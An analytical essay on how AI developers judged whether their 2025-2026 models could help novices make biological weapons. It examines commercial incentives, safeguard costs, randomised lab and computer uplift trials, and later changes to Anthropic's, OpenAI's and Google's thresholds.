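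The pending laws give little support to the charge of seeking regulatory advantage. New York's bill applied only to companies with more than $100 million in training costs, and the California amendments added a minimum of $100 million in annual revenue. Samwald and colleagues also allow simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies. These rules would have applied mainly to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few rivals of similar size.

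The argument is stronger where the rival publishes its model's weights, as Meta has done. A developer can monitor conversations and block dangerous answers only if it keeps its weights private. If regulators came to see monitoring as essential, companies that already used it would benefit. The three companies signed the EU code, but Meta declined. The three companies might therefore gain from the verdicts, but they could still sincerely believe their warnings.

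The verdicts could also have served the opposite purpose, which is to avoid regulation. A company that restrains itself can tell lawmakers that voluntary policies work and that new laws are unnecessary. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reports that the newsletter Transformer drew a different lesson, warning that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies". Because the theory fits a precautionary verdict whether it is read as a bid for regulation or as a bid to avoid it, the verdicts alone do little to confirm the theory.

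### What caution cost

The companies also had good commercial reasons to clear their models. One was computing power. Anthropic expected its new screening classifiers to add "only moderate compute overhead". Outsiders quoted in *Claude 4 You*, an online commentary on the release, guessed at figures from about 1% to perhaps 10%. One of them started from an extra cost of about 20% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and arrived at about 4% for Opus 4. If the classifiers cost the same amount to run in both cases, this implies that Opus 4 is about five times as expensive to run:

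20% / 5 = 4%

The same safeguards therefore add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model. If Claude Sonnet 4 cost about as much to run as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the classifiers would have raised that cost by roughly 20%. Anthropic had a commercial reason to leave Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, although the test results supported the same decision. The company has not said that cost influenced it.

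The safeguards also burdened legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers would sometimes block harmless requests, though it expected this to affect only a narrow range of traffic. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. According to Teran, OpenAI sorted biological questions into three levels of danger and usually gave only general answers to those in the middle, which could be risky but might also have scientific uses. Such answers may leave out details that a virologist needs.

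Anthropic offered exemptions to organisations it already had a relationship with, if they passed its checks. This would help a large research institute more than an independent scientist or a new company. Teran asked how OpenAI would vet researchers for its trusted access programme without shutting out legitimate work. Companies also risk losing customers to competitors when they wrongly block biologists.

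Delay may have been the most serious commercial consequence. Hvylya's *A Bioweapons Scare in a Hotel Room* reports that Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days because its staff were still unsure whether the model was safe, and calls this "an eternity" for a company at the frontier. Anthropic then released the model under ASL-2. If it had not cleared the model, its policy would have required ASL-3 safeguards that it had not finished preparing, and the wait could have been much longer.

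A company in that position has a strong incentive to find its model safe. Much of the evidence was open to interpretation, so a company could have cleared its model without falsifying any results. It could have given more weight to a reassuring test, accepted a cruder method or stopped looking sooner, and outsiders would rarely have noticed. Commercial pressure could therefore have led companies to understate the danger of earlier models as easily as to exaggerate the danger of later ones.

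Hopkins saw commercial benefits in caution too, arguing that rigorous biosecurity evaluations could reduce companies' liability, raise public confidence and help them compete. Those benefits are real but slow to arrive, and any company with a good safety record shares in the public's trust, while a company that delays a launch loses money immediately.

### Whether ready safeguards made caution easier

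Anthropic argued that its policy gave it an economic incentive to build safeguards in time, because otherwise it might be unable to release new models and could lose customers. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan told Perrigo while the company was finishing the ASL-3 measures. "We're trying to be proactively prepared." Preparing early would protect sales, but it would also leave Anthropic with much less to lose from a cautious verdict.

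An invented example shows how much this could matter. The cutoff for acting is again *S* / (*S* + *M*), with *S* the loss from unnecessary safeguards and *M* the loss from missing a danger. Suppose *M* is 70, running the safeguards costs 2, and waiting for engineers to build them costs another 28. Before the safeguards exist, *S* is 30 and the cutoff is

30 / (30 + 70) = 30%

Once they are ready, *S* falls to 2 and the cutoff becomes

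2 / (2 + 70) ≈ 3%

A company that put the chance of danger at 15% would release the model without safeguards in the first case and with them in the second, even though the evidence and the company's concern about biological weapons were the same in both. To outsiders, the company would seem to have discovered something or suddenly become more fearful.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's written policies tie the required safeguards to a model's capability and risk, and neither allows a company to call a model safe because protecting it would be expensive. But a precautionary verdict is partly discretionary, and people admit doubt more easily when it will not cancel a launch. All three companies already had important protections in place when they announced their verdicts.

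Having safeguards ready was not enough by itself to produce a cautious verdict. Anthropic had ASL-3 safeguards available on the day it cleared Sonnet 4, and OpenAI placed o3 below High although its monitor was already running. Causation could also run the other way, since companies may have built safeguards because they expected to need them. The effect of cost would be clearer if a company had reached a cautious verdict before its safeguards were ready and accepted a long delay. None of the three companies had to make that choice in the summer of 2025.

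## What human trials found after the verdicts

The 2025 verdicts were about what people could do with a model, but the companies had done little testing with people. Anthropic had graded written plans from small groups, OpenAI had tested novices only with its safeguards on, and Google had surveyed experts. A much larger trial was already under way in Cambridge, Massachusetts, when OpenAI and Google announced their decisions. Its results, published in February 2026, surprised most of the specialists who had tried to predict them.

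### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied biological subjects. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 of them to a control group, which had ordinary internet access with AI tools blocked, and 77 to a group that could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

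The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The models included Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, o3, o4-mini and the Gemini 2.5 series, all without safety classifiers. The researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out. Participants could use Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had placed under ASL-3, as well as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which OpenAI and Google had cleared. ChatGPT agent and Deep Think are not on the paper's list of models.

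Using low-risk materials, participants attempted five tasks that together modeled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which equipment and materials they needed. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

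The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Five people in the control group completed all three, and four in the group with AI models.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
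| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Cell culture came closest, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models and 63% of those without succeeded at cell culture, and the p-value fell to 0.025. The researchers did not adjust for testing four tasks as secondary outcomes. A strict adjustment would require a p-value below 0.0125 (0.05/4), so even this result is suggestive at best.

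Models also seem to have saved time. The group with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the group with models was ahead on 21 of them, all but the last step of DNA assembly. Because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, an early lead carries over, which makes this weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

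### Why "no significant effect" is not "no effect"

The interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but saw only nine successes in total. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing such a result. If two more people with models had succeeded, that group's rate would have been 7.8%, above the control group's.

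With so few successes in the control group, this trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

An invented example shows what such a trial can and can't settle. Suppose that beforehand there was a 30% chance that models triple the odds of success and a 70% chance that they make no difference. The trial would miss a tripling 27% of the time. If models made no difference, it would correctly find nothing significant about 95% of the time. After a result that is not significant, the chance that models triple the odds falls to

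(0.3 × 0.27) / (0.3 × 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 11%

The trial would miss a doubling 64% of the time, so the same calculation lowers the probability of a doubling only from 30% to 22%. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. The real evidence is slightly stronger than in this example because the control group did slightly better.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance of some benefit at about 85%. The pooled estimate is more sensitive than the main result but less trustworthy, because the researchers chose the method afterwards and had to assume that the tasks have something in common.

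### Novices at a computer

A trial from the same period found much larger gains on tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten had no science background, with degrees in subjects such as English, psychology and film. They answered the shorter questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and programming experience, and each typically did one long coding task, either with or without models. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a short question to 13 hours for the longest task.

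Participants could use several models at once, including o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available about halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it. The study therefore provides little evidence about the model that Anthropic had protected.

Zhang and colleagues report that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a factor of about 3.4. The larger figure appears to be a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

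(0.17 / 0.83) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 3.9

Rounding can account for the rest of the gap. Either way, people with models still got about five answers in six wrong.

A multiple this large is possible only because the control group's accuracy was just 5%, which could in principle rise twentyfold. In the laboratory trial, 55% of the control group succeeded at cell culture, so even perfect success with models would have been an improvement of only 1.8 times. The gain in cell culture was about 14 percentage points, slightly more than the 12-point gain at the computer, even though the ratio was 1.25 for cell culture and about 3.4 at the computer.

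| Test | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

The raw scores in the table are mostly higher than the overall figures, which come from a statistical adjustment. The largest multiples came from tests that are nearly impossible to pass by searching the web. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) leaves out questions that non-experts could answer that way, so a control group with only a search engine was bound to do badly. The group's score of 5.1% is not far above blind guessing. The help was real, but the test's design makes the multiple much larger than it would be for an ordinary biology problem.

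Long-Form Virology, a multi-part design exercise, was the one test without a gain, and it supports this reading. The researchers gave every participant the scientific paper the task was based on, which they suspect turned the exercise from finding literature into interpreting it and so removed much of the models' advantage. The test resembles the long virology tasks on which Opus 4 had outscored its predecessor. But the result is weak evidence about those tasks, because only about 15 people took the test and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

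Novices using models also beat experts on the VCT, 27.7% to 22.2%, and on the pathogen test, 41.3% to 31.0%. Experts scored higher on a test of molecular biology. These comparisons favor the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30.

### Why the results differ

The age of the models cannot explain the gap between these two trials, because both used mid-2025 models, including several of the same ones. The gap is also smaller than the figures of 0.79 and 4.16 suggest. The two figures are roughly comparable, because an odds ratio is close to a ratio of rates when success rates are low. The laboratory trial's interval ends at 2.62, almost exactly where the other trial's begins, so part of the difference could be chance.

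The rest probably comes mostly from the nature of the work. A correct answer from a model is enough on a written test, but a laboratory experiment can still fail because of contamination, unfamiliar equipment or a beginner's misjudgement of whether the cells look healthy. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they often needed to see how something is done. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two trials and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

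The problem was partly the participants' clumsy lab work and partly the models' advice. Hong and colleagues found that models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants with models requested materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and RAND, published a fuller analysis of the participants' conversations, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* It reports that models frequently gave incorrect advice. Novices would often have acted on errors that an expert might have noticed.

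If bad advice was a major obstacle, better models could remove it without anyone becoming more skilled at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues show that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, and give an example in which an older model recommended the wrong method and a newer one the right method. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, calling a lack of laboratory experience a weak security strategy because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. They draw on their own years in laboratories, and the 2025 trial only partly supports their argument. More than half of the control group managed cell culture, which many had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher, but very few participants completed all the tasks.

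Participants' skill with the models mattered in both trials. In the computer trial, models working alone often outscored novices using them, so the novices were losing some of the available help by overruling good answers or asking poor questions. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask about a cell culture or an unfamiliar machine. Heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture, so people may have needed to use the models differently, not just more. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

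Time may also affect the result. If a model mainly helps people start sooner, its advantage will be largest under a tight deadline and shrink as the control group catches up. Anthropic's planning trial lasted up to two days and the laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, so the ratio could be smaller in the second even if the model gave the same kind of help in both. This cannot fully explain the difference, because the control group in the computer trial hardly improved even when it had hours to spare.

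### Smaller trials and newer models

There is little other laboratory evidence. Besides Anthropic's trial with eight people, Hong and colleagues cite work from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the UK AI Security Institute, and describe such studies as rare, and either short or limited to about ten people. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped pay for the larger trial, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind advised on its design and operation. The funders had no authority over the design.

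Developers have continued to test novices on written plans. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Some used an early version of Beam, the company's new model, and others used Kimi K3, an existing model. Influenza specialists helped write the marking scheme. The result was not statistically significant, and the trial involved no laboratory work. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

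This trial is hard to compare with the others because of its baseline. Reflection wanted to know how much danger Beam would add to what Kimi K3 already offered, so the trial would find no difference if both models helped novices a great deal and to the same extent. OpenAI's and Google's thresholds use a baseline without modern chatbots, so a result like this could not show that a model was below them.

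The results from mid-2025 may understate what current models can do for a novice. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what a repeat of the laboratory trial would find, and the median forecast for the group with models was 7% success in 2026 and 11% in 2030, small increases from 5.2%. But forecasters had earlier expected progress on virology tests to come years later than it did, and they made these predictions before SecureBio and RAND had shown how much of the advice was wrong.

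### Whether novices are the right people to watch

Some critics say these trials study the wrong people. They argue that someone with partial training knows what to ask, can spot a wrong answer and may lack only one or two skills, so a model could make that person dangerous well before it helps a beginner, and a threshold based on novices would be triggered late. Past attacks offer this view some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training in science, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a researcher at an army laboratory.

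The evidence from the verdicts suggests the same. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent expected graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields to gain more than inexperienced undergraduates. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* draws a similar distinction between people from neighbouring fields, who may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge, and specialists, who mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. The laboratory trial could not test this properly because none of its participants had much experience.

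The best reply is that there are far more novices. Take the estimate of about 30,000 people with the necessary skills that Peppin and colleagues cited, and suppose that another 10 million have basic scientific training. Imagine that a model raises the first group's chance of success from 20% to 30% and the second group's from 0.01% to 0.1%. If the same small share of each group attempts an attack, the added danger is proportional to

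30,000 × 0.1 = 3,000 for the skilled group

10,000,000 × 0.0009 = 9,000 for the novices

With these invented numbers, the novices add three times as much danger, although almost all of them would still fail. No trial of 153 people could detect a change from 0.01% to 0.1%. The reply therefore gives a reason to worry about novices, but it also means even a reassuring trial doesn't cover the range of success rates that may matter most.

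In reflections published by METR (2026), Luca Righetti, who helped lead the laboratory trial, argues that experts are harder to study. Expert teams are harder to recruit, he says, success in new research is harder to define than success with an established procedure, and the studies need closer oversight. He wants researchers to begin piloting studies of experts now.

### Judging the 2025 decisions afterwards

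The laboratory trial began a month after Anthropic's decision and ended three weeks after Google's, so it would be unfair to judge the three verdicts by results that nobody could have read. Specialists at the time would probably have told a developer that models help a good deal. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them. The median forecast was 12% success without models and 27% with them. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% without models and 40% with them.

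The true result also didn't greatly change these people's view of the danger. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing it, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large outbreak caused by humans in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If precaution was reasonable before, a drop that small probably didn't change that.

The laboratory trial suggests that the inference from better answers to laboratory success was the weak part of the evidence behind the verdicts. Novices given models had access to o3, which had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions, but they completed no more of the core work than people with a search engine. High scores on such questions were therefore a poor guide to how much a beginner would achieve at the bench. The written evidence holds up better as a measure of what novices can put on paper.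 The computer trial confirmed that models can greatly improve that work, as Anthropic's planning trial had found with far fewer people.

The upper limit of the laboratory result is 2.62, just under the 2.8× that Anthropic had treated as acceptable with a real-world trial in mind. The comparison is rough, but if Anthropic had known this in May 2025, it would have had a respectable argument for keeping Opus 4 under ASL-2. The argument would still have had gaps, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, the interval for virus production alone extends to 3.29, and participants may have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would.

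The trial can't show whether Opus 4 was a step beyond earlier models, either. Participants chose freely among three companies' products, and Claude models generated only about a quarter of the text. A small average effect therefore applies as much to the models OpenAI and Google had cleared as to the one Anthropic had protected. It makes those clearances look more justified but doesn't show whether anything changed in the summer of 2025.

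Righetti's experience also shows how slow and expensive it would have been to wait for proof. A team of four spent more than a year preparing and running the trial, which cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was in progress. In his post for METR, Righetti therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. He also urges developers to have working safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

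That arrangement depends on being able to change course. A company that keeps its model's weights private can tighten safeguards after a bad trial result and relax them after a reassuring one. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it left open the option of relaxing its safeguards later. But a trial of last summer's models is a weak reason to relax the safeguards on this year's, and Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6 by the time the laboratory results appeared.

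## Verdicts on other models, 2025 to 2026

Developers kept releasing models while the laboratory trial ran and its organisers analysed the results. Their decisions about those models help to interpret the three precautionary verdicts. If a company cleared its weaker models, its tests could still distinguish between models. If another developer published no verdict on a model of similar ability, something besides capability determined who issued one.

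### Models that received no precautionary verdict

On 5 August 2025, 19 days after ChatGPT agent and two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download. Users of such a model can train away its refusals, so OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version itself by training the larger model further to do as well as possible on biology tasks, with web browsing available. Even this version scored below o3, and OpenAI concluded that it had not reached High. OpenAI also tested other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1, and found that they came close to this version of gpt-oss on most tests.

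The test of gpt-oss was demanding because it measured what a skilled attacker could turn the model into. But the conclusion depended on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had cleared while describing its models as on the cusp of High. The lower score shows that gpt-oss was safer than o3, but o3's own clearance was uncertain.

OpenAI would also have lost far more from a precautionary verdict on gpt-oss. It cannot monitor a model that other people run, so treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant not releasing it. In the formula *S* / (*S* + *M*), *S* would have been the value of the whole release. *M*, the loss from missing a danger, was larger too, because nobody can recall published weights. OpenAI had good reason to test gpt-oss more thoroughly than its other models, and a strong incentive to find it safe.

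Anthropic released a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, under ASL-2 in October 2025, explaining that testing had shown only limited risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A few weeks earlier it had put the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, although Sonnet 4 had been under ASL-2 in May. Anthropic was therefore still separating its models by capability, but within four months it had extended the stronger safeguards from its largest models to its middle range.

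xAI took a different approach. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives biology scores for a faster version of Grok 4, the company's leading model. With safeguards removed, Grok 4 Fast scored 54.5% on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), 39.0% on a test of understanding laboratory protocols, and 85.2% on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Justen had found o3 at about twice the level of expert virologists on the VCT's text-only questions. The experts averaged 22.1% on the full test, so Grok 4 Fast was probably at least as good as o3 at this kind of question. Grok 4 itself was slightly more capable.

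xAI also accepted one of the most alarming readings of the outside evidence. Citing Brent and McKelvey, it wrote that frontier models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" to creating biological weapons. Yet it did not say whether Grok 4 Fast had crossed a capability threshold. It cautioned that a high score was a sign of capability and "not necessarily increased risk", and judged that the model posed a low risk of malicious use with its mitigations in place.

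Those mitigations included filters for biological and chemical weapons on all of xAI's products. The filters resemble the classifiers Anthropic introduced with ASL-3, though xAI did not publish enough to show whether they were as strong. A developer that runs such filters on every model does not have to issue a verdict on which models need them.

Meta and DeepSeek published less evidence about their models' biological abilities. Meta wrote in its model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, that it had run expert-designed tests, but it published no biology scores. DeepSeek released an update to R1 six days after Anthropic launched Opus 4, and in June Epoch AI found no biological evaluations from the company. OpenAI's comparison with gpt-oss was therefore better public evidence about R1's biological ability than anything DeepSeek had published by then.

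| Model | Date | Published evidence on biology | Verdict | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Description of tests, no scores | None | None |
| DeepSeek R1 update | May 2025 | None | None | None |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Worst-case training, comparison with o3 and open models | Below High | Scored below o3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | Three question sets | None on a threshold | Low risk with safeguards |
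| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Tests for the ASL-3 threshold | ASL-2 | Limited risk |

Companies cleared gpt-oss and Haiku 4.5, which is evidence against the idea that they had simply begun calling every model dangerous. The clearances also show that tests could still rank models after they had stopped showing that the best ones were safe. However, a ranking can clear a model only if the company has good grounds for placing the danger threshold above that model.

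Whether a model received a precautionary verdict depended heavily on its developer's policy. Grok 4 Fast had virology scores that could have concerned a company with a rule like Anthropic's, but xAI assessed the risk that remained after its safeguards. DeepSeek published neither tests nor a verdict, which is not evidence that its models were safe or dangerous. The number of precautionary verdicts is therefore a poor guide to which models could help a novice, because it mostly reflects which developers had promised to test for that and report the result.

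The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the 2025 verdicts as a group, stating that several companies had added safeguards because their testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The previous year's edition had warned that ruling out such risks was becoming harder. The 2026 description fits OpenAI's verdict less well than the other two. It also covers only the companies' positions at launch, and Google had changed its position before the report appeared.

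### Google settles its question and changes its definition

The three companies followed different paths after the summer of 2025, though all of them kept extra safeguards on later models.

| Date | Model | Verdict at the level in question in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5, thinking version | Treated as High without "definitive evidence" |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Neither the alert threshold nor the CCL reached, mitigations kept |
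| June 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology model | Tests "met our threshold for High capability" |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Treated as over the threshold |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Treated as over the threshold |

Only Google answered the question it had left open, concluding by November 2025 that Deep Think had not reached the CCL. It did not publish the analysis or say whether it had used the definition in force at the launch or the one it adopted in September.

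Google DeepMind's August definition of the CCL covered a substantial increase in the ability of actors with few resources to cause a mass casualty event. The new version, CBRN Uplift Level 1, covers "low to medium resourced actors" and requires "additional expected harm at severe scale". Including better-resourced attackers makes the level easier to reach. The requirement for expected harm could make it harder, because a large relative improvement in an attacker's chance of success may add little expected harm if success remains very unlikely.

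An invented case shows how the new definition works. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.2% to 0.4%. If ten such attackers try each year and each success would kill 10,000 people, the model adds

10 × 0.002 × 10,000 = 200 expected deaths a year

With one attempt every ten years, it adds 2. The old definition was based only on the doubling of ability, which is the same in both cases, while the new one also depends on how many people try. But Google published no figure for "severe scale", so someone still has to judge whether 2 or 200 is enough.

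The change had a striking result for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind found that the model was significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench and not significantly different on the VCT. Yet Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold in August, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it in November. Let *A* be the old alert threshold and *A*′ the new one, and let *c*₂ and *c*₃ be the capabilities of Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. If *c*₃ is at least as large as *c*₂, then

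*A*′ > *c*₃ ≥ *c*₂ ≥ *A*

and Google had raised the threshold. It described the revised framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

The inequality is only suggestive, because capability can't really be reduced to a single number. Deep Think works on several hypotheses at once, and it may have been better at planning a whole attack even if Gemini 3 Pro was better at short questions. The experts who tested Gemini 3 Pro found minimal uplift over the web, mostly from saving time. Outside testers thought the model could save time for technically trained users but gave less trained users little help and sometimes made things worse for them. These findings are more reassuring than the expert survey on Deep Think, and Google could have cleared Gemini 3 Pro under either definition.

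Google also considered evidence that no company had in August, the preliminary results of a randomised laboratory trial with novices. The Frontier Model Forum partly funded the trial, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro. It appears to be the eight-week trial that Hong and colleagues published three months later. Google acknowledged that the results concerned an earlier model, but treated them as a useful sign of how well people can turn a model's information into physical work.

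Google made its written rule more cautious even though its verdict had become more reassuring. It now includes a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat analysis. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies mitigations to match, a response it had improvised for Deep Think in August 2025. The EU's code of practice, which Google had signed, has a similar margin, but Google did not give the code as its reason. Google went further than the rule required for Gemini 3 Pro, keeping its CBRN mitigations as a precaution despite finding that the model had not reached even the alert threshold.

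### OpenAI's closest approach to a positive finding

OpenAI never withdrew the High label. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applies it to the thinking version of GPT-5, which OpenAI describes as the successor to o3. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) extends it to a family of models, including Luna, the cheapest. In August 2026, OpenAI also applied it to updated versions of Sol and Luna. Each time, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" the models as High in biology, but that none of them reached High in AI self-improvement.

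The firmest wording on biology concerns GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI trained for life sciences research and offered only to approved organisations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's biological and chemical evaluations "met our threshold for High capability" and fell below the Critical one. This reads as a positive finding, unlike the sentence about lacking definitive evidence. But later in the document OpenAI returned to the phrase "treating this launch as High capability", so the change may be one of wording.

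OpenAI had improved its tests since ChatGPT agent. It now gave its virology questions in the harder format, where several answers may be correct. It also had a new set of 156 troubleshooting questions. Scientists with doctorates had written three for each of 52 protocols they had used in their own laboratories. Those who had adapted a protocol from a publication had to change several steps, which made it less likely that a model could look up the answer.

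OpenAI also published levels of concern for two design tests, which helps answer the complaint that it never said what result would matter. In one test, a model sees five similar proteins and must find the one that binds to a target. A random pick would be right 20% of the time, and OpenAI set the level of concern at 50%. It reasoned that biological projects have many steps and that errors build up. If a project had three steps of equal difficulty, the chance of completing all three would be

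0.2³ = 0.8% at the level of chance

0.5³ = 12.5% at the level of concern

The other test requires a model to beat a freely available design method 80% of the time, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell well short. Both tests concern advanced design work, so they provide little evidence about whether a beginner could reproduce a known threat, which is what High covers. None of the six tests listed for the model measured what novices could do with it, so the firmer wording did not rest on the kind of evidence that was missing in July 2025.

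The finding also placed little extra burden on OpenAI, which had planned from the start to restrict access to vetted institutions. OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and, unlike with its flagship models, did not use automated monitors to block answers in real time. A company can readily say that a model is highly capable in biology when the model is built for biology and the public cannot use it.

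OpenAI has been more definite about hacking. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, "meets our Critical threshold" for cybersecurity, a level above High. OpenAI said that with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

The contrast probably has more to do with what companies can test than with how cautious they are. A developer can give a model real software in a controlled setting and see whether the model can break in. This test is close to the complete harmful act, so success is strong evidence of danger. In biology, a developer can test only parts of the process. OpenAI was willing to make a positive finding about hacking, which suggests that its caution over biology reflects missing evidence rather than a general habit of avoiding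 firm conclusions.

### Anthropic leaves its question open

When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it said it was still evaluating whether ASL-3 was necessary. Sixteen months later, it had not reached an answer. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold. It treated Mythos 5.1 as passing because the model was generally more capable than earlier models it had treated the same way.

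Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, introduced regular risk reports covering all of the company's models. Anthropic now calls the novice threshold CB-1, and has dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the definition and added that the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The definition also requires that a model help with both creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it, which is the stricter reading of the ambiguous 2025 policy. As written, CB-1 is harder to reach than the old threshold, but Anthropic has not used the change to clear a model.

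The company has less reason to settle the question than it had in 2025. It wrote in the Mythos 5.1 card that when the necessary protections are already in place, it "may spend less time" discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is sensible, since the answer would not change the safeguards, but it means the public may never learn whether Opus 4 needed them.

The argument from earlier models is sound, within limits. If Anthropic cannot clear one model, it cannot clear a more capable one on the same evidence. But the method carries any initial mistake forward. If Opus 4 was harmless, comparing each new model with the last would never reveal it, because every comparison would start from a model that Anthropic had already decided to protect. In May 2025, comparisons with a cleared model had helped clear Sonnet 4, which carried the opposite risk of repeating a mistaken clearance.

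The test scores have not settled the matter either. On the two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. When Anthropic tested Opus 4, a score above 0.80 was supposed to rule in ASL-3. The company now calls such a score "notable". Although Mythos 5.1 scored above 0.80 on both tasks, Anthropic concluded from the automated results only that its capabilities "may" cross CB-1.

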